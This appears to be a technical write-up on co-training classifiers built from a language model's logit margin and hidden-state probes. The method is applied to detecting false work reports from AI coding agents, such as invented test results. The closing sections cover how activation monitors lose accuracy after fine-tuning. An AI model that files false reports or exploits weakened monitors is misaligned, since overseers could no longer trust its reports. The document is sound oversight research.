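Total noise, η, must stay below 1 because 1 − η is the rate at which true positives receive a positive label minus the rate at which true negatives do. DeBERTa labelled 38.3% of the true "yes" questions "yes", but also 32.4% of the true "no" questions. When η is 1, these two rates are equal and the pseudo-labels contain no information about the answer. When η is above 1, true "no" questions are labelled "yes" more often than true "yes" questions are, and a classifier trained on these labels will tend to learn the opposite of the task.

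Labels whose total noise η is just below the limit are of little practical use, because the number of examples needed for learning depends on 1/(1 − η). This factor is about 14 when η is 0.93. In the next round, η for T0's confident labels was 0.98, which raises the factor to 50. For T0's starting labels on CB, the factor was only 1.3. Even when η is low, Blum and Mitchell's guarantee holds only if the errors within each class are random.

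An audit that samples each predicted class separately could have caught this problem. It measures the precision of the "yes" labels and the precision of the "no" labels, and total noise is below 1 exactly when the two add up to more than 1. For BoolQ, the sum was 0.40 + 0.66 = 1.06. With 75 trusted labels per class, the 95% interval would run from about 0.91 to 1.21. Because this interval includes 1, the experimenter couldn't have distinguished these labels from random ones, which is reason enough not to train on them.

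The timing of the audit might matter, because Lang and colleagues report these figures only from the first training step onwards, not for T0's initial labels. DeBERTa labelled 64% of its confident examples "no", although only 38% of BoolQ answers are "no". Anyone who knew roughly how common each answer is could have noticed this warning sign without an audit. Lang and colleagues give no AUC for T0, so it is unclear whether moving its threshold would have fixed the labels.

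Low precision doesn't always make co-training fail. In one round on TREC, only 39% of the label model's confident labels for one type of question were right. After DeBERTa trained on those labels, 58% of its own confident labels for that type were right, and they improved the label model in later rounds. That type makes up 23% of TREC questions, so 39% is far better than chance. On BoolQ, the precisions of 40% and 66% were barely above the base rates of 38% and 62%. An audit should therefore compare each label's precision with how common that label is, as well as with the accuracy the final classifier needs.

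### CB: accurate labels but too few examples

On CB, the views looked good and both models' labels would have passed an audit. In the first round, 89% of T0's confident labels were correct. After training on them, DeBERTa selected labels that were 98% accurate.

The problem began when T0 trained on DeBERTa's labels. CB has only 250 training examples. After a tenth were set aside for validation, 50% coverage left 112 to train a soft prompt with 40,960 parameters. The soft prompt overfitted, and the accuracy of T0's next confident labels fell sharply. DeBERTa then trained on these worse labels, and eventually the two classifiers made almost identical predictions, both with 67.9% accuracy.

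Neither check would reliably have predicted this. T0's 80.4% with full labels is rather low and might have raised doubts, but it's far above the 67.9% that co-training reached. The experimenter would have done better to compare the number of pseudo-labels with the size of the classifier, or to audit the labels again after the first round. Lang and colleagues suggest starting with more than 50% coverage or using a less flexible classifier. The much simpler label model improved from 76.8% to 83.5% on the same dataset.

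In all three T0 experiments, the two classifiers finished within 0.7 points of each other whether co-training succeeded or failed, so similar final accuracy is not evidence that co-training worked.

### Estimating the ceilings on a new task

Full-label results are unavailable on a new task because they require the labels that co-training is supposed to replace. The RTE results used 2,490 labelled examples and the BoolQ results used 9,427. With a few hundred trusted labels, an experimenter can only estimate how well each view performs after a small amount of training.

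For GPT-3's outputs on RTE, this would probably have been enough. The label model is simple and learns from few examples. If it had been right on 68% of 300 held-out examples, the 95% interval would have run from about 63% to 73%, well below DeBERTa's accuracy.

Results on BoolQ would have been harder to interpret. DeBERTa started without any training on similar questions, so with 300 labels it might have done no better than always answering "yes". The experimenter could easily have concluded that DeBERTa's hidden states lacked the necessary information, when the model actually needed more examples. Stopping would still have been right, because a classifier that needs thousands of accurate labels won't learn much from thousands of nearly random ones.

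### Recent systems

Most co-training work from 2025 and 2026 either states the assumptions about the views without testing them or does not use separate views. In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, two networks learn from a language model's labels, and both read the same text. To keep the networks different, the method first trains them on separate halves of the trusted labels and then weights the language model's labels differently for each.

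Each label's weight depends on c, the average probability a network has given that label during training, and v, how much that probability has varied. One network's labels get the weight c + v, computed from the other network's record, and the other network's labels get c − v. If c is 0.5 and v is 0.4 in both records, the same label gets a weight of 0.9 for one network and 0.1 for the other.

On three datasets of reviews and questions, the weights reduced error more than the second network did. Two networks trained without the weights had an average error of 37.2%, compared with 33.9% for a single network with randomly chosen weights of either kind and 33.0% for the full method. The weights were compared with the true labels only afterwards, and correct labels tended to have higher weights.

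They also tried ordinary co-training without the language model's labels. On MNLI, with 150 labelled examples, its error was 63.6%, compared with about 67% for random guessing among the three answers. Two classifiers that start close to chance, like those on BoolQ, can give each other very little useful information through their labels.

*TRiCo* uses two views, each from a different image model. It asserts that the views are approximately conditionally independent because the models differ in architecture and training, but it doesn't test this. The claim is doubtful because both models in the main experiments have the same architecture and receive the same picture. Among photographs of dogs, for example, one view is likely to reveal the breed, pose and background, which makes the other view easier to predict.

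Theoretical work relies on the same assumption. Xu and Ding (2026), in *GNN-as-Judge*, combine a language model with a graph network, which classifies a document partly by the documents it links to. They prove a lower bound on the accuracy of the labels on which the two agree. If the models are right with probabilities p and q, there are C classes, and mistakes are independent and evenly spread over the wrong classes, the bound is

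pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(C − 1)].

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on a task with seven classes. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, the labels they agree on will be right about 97% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, those labels will be right only 70% of the time.

*Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (Pan and Woodard, 2025) assumes both sufficiency and conditional independence. It derives an error bound that improves as the views become more independent and agree more often. Its evidence is a simulation that plots an assumed formula for this benefit, and it leaves experiments on real data to future work. Rothenberger and Diochnos remain an exception because they tested their image views before training.

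Peng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Golden Teacher*, come closer to a real test. They co-train a language model and a graph network on linked documents, such as research papers that cite each other, with as few as three labels per class. They argue that the two models have complementary weaknesses, because the language model relies on text and the graph network relies on links. But the inputs overlap, since the language model's prompt includes the titles of linked papers and the graph network starts from a numerical version of each paper's text.

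The measurements only partly support the argument. On a large set of computer science papers, the graph network was initially wrong on about 85% of papers with a single link and 65% of those with many links. The language model was wrong on about half, regardless of how many links a paper had. It was therefore more accurate on average in both groups, although the graph network could still correct its mistakes on individual papers. Both models were right on 167 of 1,000 test papers at the start and on 414 in the language model's best round.

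Peng and colleagues also tested selecting labels by agreement. On Citeseer, another set of research papers, accuracy was 77.1% when each model gave the other its most confident labels and 72.2% when the models kept only labels they agreed on. Both figures come from the round with the best test accuracy, so they are probably somewhat too high. Agreement probably did worse because neither model learns much from labels it already predicts.

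Peng and colleagues used the benchmark's true labels to measure these errors so that they could explain their results, not to decide whether to begin. They could have run an audit before the first exchange. On Cora, a smaller set of papers, they trained on 21 labelled papers and set aside another 500 for validation, more than enough to estimate how often both models were wrong.

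## What to do when a view is insufficient or the views conflict

Co-training may still be usable after a failed check. Sometimes moving a cut-off is enough, and an experimenter should try simple repairs before paying for more trusted labels. The table covers the most likely results when one view is a language model's logit margin and the other is its hidden states.

| Test result | What to do | Reason |
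|---|---|---|
| The margin ranks reports well but the answers are near chance | Refit the threshold, or reverse the sign if the AUC is far below 0.5 | The view contains the information and only the cut-off is wrong |
| The probe is good but the margin's AUC is near 0.5 | Try another prompt, then train the probe on trusted labels alone | The margin's labels would be almost random |
| The margin is good but the probe is poor and still improving with more labels | Let the margin teach the probe, and not the reverse | The probe lacks examples and has nothing to teach yet |
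| Both views are poor | Try other layers, prompts and probes, then abandon co-training | Exchanging labels would spread noise |
| Confident labels fail the audit | Tighten the cut-offs and audit the new region | Mistakes may be rarer at higher confidence |
| Each view has only part of the evidence | Train one classifier on both views joined | Neither classifier can learn the label alone |
| Confident conflicts follow a pattern | Find out what each classifier predicts, then correct the prompt or the labels | More rounds can't reconcile two targets |
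| Both views pass, and each is confident where the other is not | Co-train, and audit again after the first round | Each classifier has something to teach the other |

### Repairing a view

Repairs should follow a fixed order because changing one part can undo a repair to another. A new prompt changes the margin's offset, so the experimenter should settle the prompt and layer first, then fit the threshold, and then draw the audit sample.

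If the audit fails, the errors it found may suggest a stricter cut-off, but that cut-off has to be tested on newly labelled examples. Often only one class fails. If the positive pseudo-labels are unreliable, an experimenter can still combine the negative ones with a few trusted positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim did something similar with spam, but their negatives had true labels, so pseudo-labelled negatives need to pass their own audit. A stricter cut-off also leaves mostly easy examples, and a classifier trained on those may do worse on harder ones.

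### Letting one view teach the other

A classifier on the margin is a single cut-off, so labels from a probe can barely improve it. If the margin passes its audit and the probe has only a dozen labels, the experimenter can train the probe once on the margin's confident labels and skip further rounds of co-training.

The probe may then copy the margin. Wang and Zhou (2007) prove in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* that when pseudo-labels vastly outnumber trusted labels, the student agrees with its teacher almost everywhere. The proof assumes that the student can learn the teacher's rule. A linear probe on the final layer meets this assumption because it can adopt the weights that produce the margin.

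A probe on a middle layer can't copy the margin so directly, which is a reason to prefer one here. Giving each trusted label more weight in training should also help. The probe's accuracy on reports that the margin misjudged will show whether this worked.

### Joining the views

Some labels, such as whether a statement is a lie, depend on a comparison between the views. Predicting them requires a single classifier that takes both views as input, and it may need to multiply features from one view by features from the other.

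If each view is fairly good alone, the experimenter can keep two classifiers, put their confidence scores on the same scale, and follow whichever is more confident. Wang and Zhou (2017) show that this combined rule beats the better classifier if it makes fewer mistakes than that classifier on disputed examples. In the worked audit, the probe was wrong on 24 of the 75 confident disagreements, so the combined rule would have to be wrong on fewer than 24. Wang and Zhou's guarantee assumes that the classifiers predict independently on disputed examples, which is doubtful for two views from one run, but counting mistakes in an audit doesn't require that assumption.

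### When neither view is sufficient

No realistic view of a work report determines the label exactly, as Blum and Mitchell's theory requires. Wang and Zhou's 2017 analysis asks what co-training can still achieve. Let φ(x) be the probability that an example is positive, given what one view shows. They define the insufficiency of the view as

Υ = 1 − average of |2φ(x) − 1|,

and prove that it is twice η, the lowest error that any classifier on that view can reach. If a view implies a probability of either 90% or 10% for every report, |2φ(x) − 1| is always 0.8. Υ is then 0.2 and η is 10%.

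The analysis relies on confident predictions. Each classifier gives a score between −1 and 1, whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is the confidence. The **margin assumption** is that two classifiers with similar error rates also give similar scores. More exactly, a classifier's score on any example differs from that of the view's best classifier by at most a constant C times the difference between their error rates. If the classifiers trained on the first few labels have an error rate of at most R, any score at least as large as

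γ = C(R − η)

then has the same sign as the best classifier's score.

In one idealised case, Wang and Zhou find that C can be as small as π. The cut-off γ is then 0.31 if R is 10 percentage points above η, but at 32 points above η it exceeds 1 and no prediction can qualify. The theory can therefore fail because there are too few starting labels, no matter how good the views are.

Matching the best classifier still doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the best classifier on an insufficient view makes mistakes. Suppose at least one view gives a confident label to every unlabelled example. With enough unlabelled data, the error of each classifier after training is at most

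(η₁ + η₂ + d)/2 + ε,

where d is how often the two best classifiers disagree and ε is a small allowance for sampling error. The first term is the share of examples on which at least one of the best classifiers is wrong. With η₁ = 8%, η₂ = 12% and d = 10%, it is 15%, which is worse than either view could do by itself.

A second condition, the **information assumption**, removes this penalty by requiring each view's best classifier to be right wherever that view is informative enough. All the confident labels are then correct, and each classifier comes within ε of the lowest error possible with its own view, which is 8% for one and 12% for the other in the example.

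Read literally, the information assumption is very strict. If a view implies a 90% probability for a group of reports, the best classifier is wrong on a tenth of them, so the assumption rules out such groups unless 90% counts as uninformative. Wang and Zhou consider a looser version in which a small share of examples are both confidently labelled and wrong. The final error is then close to η plus that share, though this rests on a heuristic argument, not a proof. An audit can estimate the share. If a view confidently labels half the sessions and 4% of those labels are wrong, the share is 2%, and the limits in the example rise to about 10% and 14%.

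### How disagreement can make up for missing information

Usually some examples get no confident label from either view in the first round. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the shares that each view labels confidently, and ν the share that only one of them does. Together they cover

μ = (μ₁ + μ₂ + ν)/2

of the unlabelled examples. Wang and Zhou prove that co-training can still bring each view close to its lowest error if the first round covers more than

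(∛(n²l) − l)/(n − l),

where l is the number of trusted labels and n the number of examples in total. Each later round must also add new confident labels until none are left to add.

The required coverage is 22% for 12 trusted labels among 1,000 examples and 26% for 435 among about 20,000 sessions. In the invented counts used earlier to illustrate agreement, each view labelled 20% of sessions, and exactly one view was confident on 22%. Together they covered 31%, enough to meet the 26% requirement. They would have fallen short if both had been confident about the same 20%. Disagreement therefore helps when one view is confident and the other is unsure, but not when both are confident and give different labels.

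The minimum exists because confidently labelled examples are not a random sample. Wang and Zhou assume that training on m such examples can multiply a classifier's excess error (the part above η) by up to n/m, compared with a random sample of the same size. A larger training set reduces the excess error by a factor of √(l/m), so the net factor is

(n/m)√(l/m).

With 12 trusted labels and 1,000 examples, the factor is 1 when m is 229, so training on fewer than 229 examples may not help at all. When m is 500, the factor falls to 0.31.

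They show that this assumption holds for conditionally independent views and expect, but don't show, that it extends to weakly dependent ones. A model's outputs and hidden states are strongly dependent, so coverage above 26% is a reasonable minimum for these views but doesn't guarantee success.

Sridharan and Kakade, in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, relax sufficiency in nearly the opposite way. Their ε limits how much either view can add about the label once the other is known, so it is a property of the views and not a sampling error. Wang and Zhou explain that the resulting guarantee applies to co-regularisation, which trains both classifiers together and penalises disagreement on unlabelled examples. The penalty makes sense if the views contain nearly the same information about the label. Otherwise, it can lead to choosing two classifiers that agree over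 the two best ones.

The margin adds no information to the final hidden state, so ε for these two views is the information the hidden state adds about the label beyond the margin. Suppose a classifier on the margin has an average loss of 0.65 bits, and adding the hidden state reduces it to 0.60, which suggests an ε of about 0.05. The error bound would then rise by √0.05, or about 0.2, which is too much for the bound to be useful even with such a small difference between the views. An experimenter can still use the estimate of ε to choose a method. A small ε favours methods that reward agreement, while a large one favours exchanging confident labels or joining the views.

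### Asking for labels where the views conflict

When the two classifiers disagree on an example, a trusted label is sure to correct at least one of them. In *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2006) give this as the reason Co-Testing, their method of asking a person to label such examples, needs few labels. In *On Multi-View Active Learning and the Combination with Semi-Supervised Learning*, Wang and Zhou prove that under the expansion assumption, the number of labels needed for an error rate ε grows roughly with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. Cutting the target error from 10% to 1% would then roughly double the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it by ten.

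Co-Testing ignores unlabelled examples when it trains its classifiers. In a separate paper from their work on predicting success, Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002) combined it with a relative of co-training called Co-EM. In Co-EM, one classifier gives every unlabelled example a probability for each label, the other trains on those probabilities, and they swap roles. Because the probabilities can change in every round, a wrong guess is not permanent. The combined method, Co-EMT, works as follows:

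1. Run Co-EM for two rounds on all the labelled and unlabelled examples.
2. Find the examples on which the two classifiers now disagree.
3. Ask a person to label one on which both are about equally confident.
4. Add the label and repeat until the budget is spent.

Muslea and colleagues tested it on their 60 newsgroup tasks, which combined five levels of incompatibility, from 0% to 40%, with three levels of dependence between the views. They controlled dependence by building each class from one, two or four distinct subgroups. With four subgroups, even when the class is known, one view of an example reveals its subgroup and so a lot about the other view. False work reports probably have subgroups too, such as invented test results and wrong counts.

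Every method used 40 trusted labels. Co-EMT and Co-Testing started with labels for 10 random examples and chose the other 30 examples to label, while co-training, Co-EM and EM (which uses a single view) received labels for 40 random examples. All except Co-Testing also had at least 600 unlabelled examples.

Co-EMT had the lowest average error in all 15 combinations of incompatibility and dependence. Its lead was statistically significant in all 15 against Co-Testing, 13 against co-training, 12 against EM and 10 against Co-EM. Co-training and Co-EM came close when each class had a single subgroup, which made the views independent. EM came close when there were four subgroups and at least 20% incompatibility.

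Dependence between the views hardly affected Co-EMT. Muslea and colleagues suggest that labels exchanged between dependent views stay within the subgroup they came from, whereas asking a person for a label can reach a new subgroup. But every method, including Co-EMT, did worse when the views were incompatible, that is, had different targets. Asking a person about conflicts is therefore a better remedy for dependent views than for incompatible ones.

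On two real tasks, the methods had these error rates in percent, with 65 labels for course pages and 100 for web advertisements.

| Method | Course pages | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Co-EMT | 3.98 | 5.75 |
| Co-Testing | 4.80 | 7.70 |
| Co-EM | 5.08 | 7.80 |
| Co-training | 5.18 | 7.54 |
| EM | 5.32 | 8.55 |

Co-EMT's rule of requesting labels for examples on which the views disagree with equal confidence might work less well on work reports. Muslea and colleagues expected incompatible examples to be ambiguous in one view, as when links with the same words lead to different kinds of page. That view would have low confidence, so Co-EMT would usually skip the example. But if the margin and the probe have different targets, they can disagree about an honest report of failure while both are highly confident, and Co-EMT would keep requesting labels for such reports. The first few labels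 would reveal the mismatch, and the experimenter should then correct the target instead of collecting more labels.

Examples that confident predictions can't reach also need labels. *A New Analysis of Co-Training* (Wang and Zhou, 2010) treats each view as a graph that links similar examples. If links join only examples with the same label, co-training labels everything correctly exactly when a chain of links, each from either view, connects every unlabelled example to one with a trusted label. An experimenter could link each session to its nearest neighbours in each view and look for connected groups with no trusted label. Real links will sometimes join examples with different labels, so this check can find groups that need a label but can't prove that the other groups will be labelled correctly.

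Labels chosen by either method are for training only. They come from conflicts or gaps, so they can't replace a random audit.

### Falling back on supervised learning

If no repair works, the experimenter can train on the trusted labels alone. Even when the checks pass, it is worth comparing co-training against this supervised baseline. Mey and Loog describe a result by Krijthe and Loog showing that, for a broad family of classifiers and under mild conditions, there is always some possible labelling of the unlabelled examples for which the semi-supervised classifier does worse on them than its supervised counterpart. Without assumptions about the data, no such method is guaranteed to improve on supervised training.

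The fallback can perform poorly when labels are very scarce. In an earlier run of the newsgroup experiment, Co-Testing did worst of four methods because 40 well-chosen labels were too few for 10,448 word features. With 65 to 100 labels on the real tasks, it did about as well as co-training. A few hundred labels for work reports may well be enough for supervised learning to compete.

The experimenter can train on the audit labels at this point, but then has to switch to cross-validation by repository because the labels are no longer an independent test. Labels from a stratified audit also keep their sampling weights. By a standard approximation, the 300 weighted labels in the worked audit give about as precise an estimate of overall accuracy as 165 random ones.

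### Repeating the checks after each round

Passing an audit before training is weak evidence of label quality two rounds later. On CB, the labels were 98% accurate at one step and much less accurate at the next. But a full audit in every round takes a lot of labeling. Five rounds of 59 clean labels require 295 in total, and if each test has a 5% chance of passing labels with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one such mistake over the five rounds is up to 23%. Keeping the overall chance at 5% requires 90 clean labels per round, or 450 in total.

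Keeping one random sample out of training and scoring it again after each round saves labeling, because the true labels don't change when the classifiers do. If the sample has 300 transcripts, about 150 fall in a view's confident region at 50% coverage. Using this sample to decide when to stop co-training makes its final score slightly too optimistic, so the experimenter should save some new labels for the final evaluation.

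Disagreement can be measured without extra labels, but it shows only whether the classifiers have stopped changing each other. In their 2007 experiments, Wang and Zhou stopped training once the disagreement rate had changed by less than 0.1 percentage points over three consecutive rounds. On course pages with 24 starting labels, the rule stopped training after 20 rounds, with errors of 12.4% and 12.1%. Forty more rounds gave 11.3% and 12.2%. The rule saved time there with little loss of accuracy, but it would also have stopped training on CB, where the two classifiers had settled on the same wrong answers.

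### Repeating the checks after a model update

Updating a model can break a probe that reads its hidden states, even if the new model is just as capable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and retested them unchanged after twelve kinds of model update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small set of added weights. In three of these seven, Duan merged the added weights into the model, and one, QLoRA, fine-tuned a model that was already quantised.

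The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and distinguished prompts a model should refuse from safe ones that only look dangerous. The study used six layers, with five training samples for each, and made 2,520 before-and-after comparisons.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
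| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The damage also depended on the task. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of comparisons for personal information but in only 7.9% for refusal. One likely reason is that some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, though safety training did not harm the refusal probe in the same way.

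The 2,520 comparisons all come from two models and four datasets, so they are far from independent, and the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. But the difference between quantisation and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is too large to dismiss.

AUC can also understate the problem for co-training, because co-training uses only the most confident labels. For high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by 0.014, but the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The experimenter should therefore test an updated model at the cut-offs that co-training uses.

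Most of the information survived fine-tuning. In 42 comparisons, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the old and new models on the same prompts, learns a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but by a lenient criterion, which required only that a case regain half the lost AUC or end above 0.70. The averages are more convincing. For personal information, AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

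Using information available before the update, Duan could partly predict which probes would fail, even for types of update the predictor had not seen. For an unseen model, the predictor was barely better than a table of past averages. It can help decide which probes to test first, but not which to skip.

The study didn't test logit margins. Fine-tuning could easily shift a margin's offset, since even a change of prompt wording does. The map back to the old hidden states would not fix the new model's answers. After any fine-tuning, the experimenter should refit the threshold and audit both views again. After quantisation, a smaller spot check is probably enough.

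If the coding agent that writes the reports is updated, the judging model's hidden states need no realignment because that model hasn't changed. But the new agent may phrase its reports differently or make new kinds of mistakes, and the old audit labels describe the old agent's reports. The experimenter therefore needs a new random sample of the new agent's reports before using either view to label its work.
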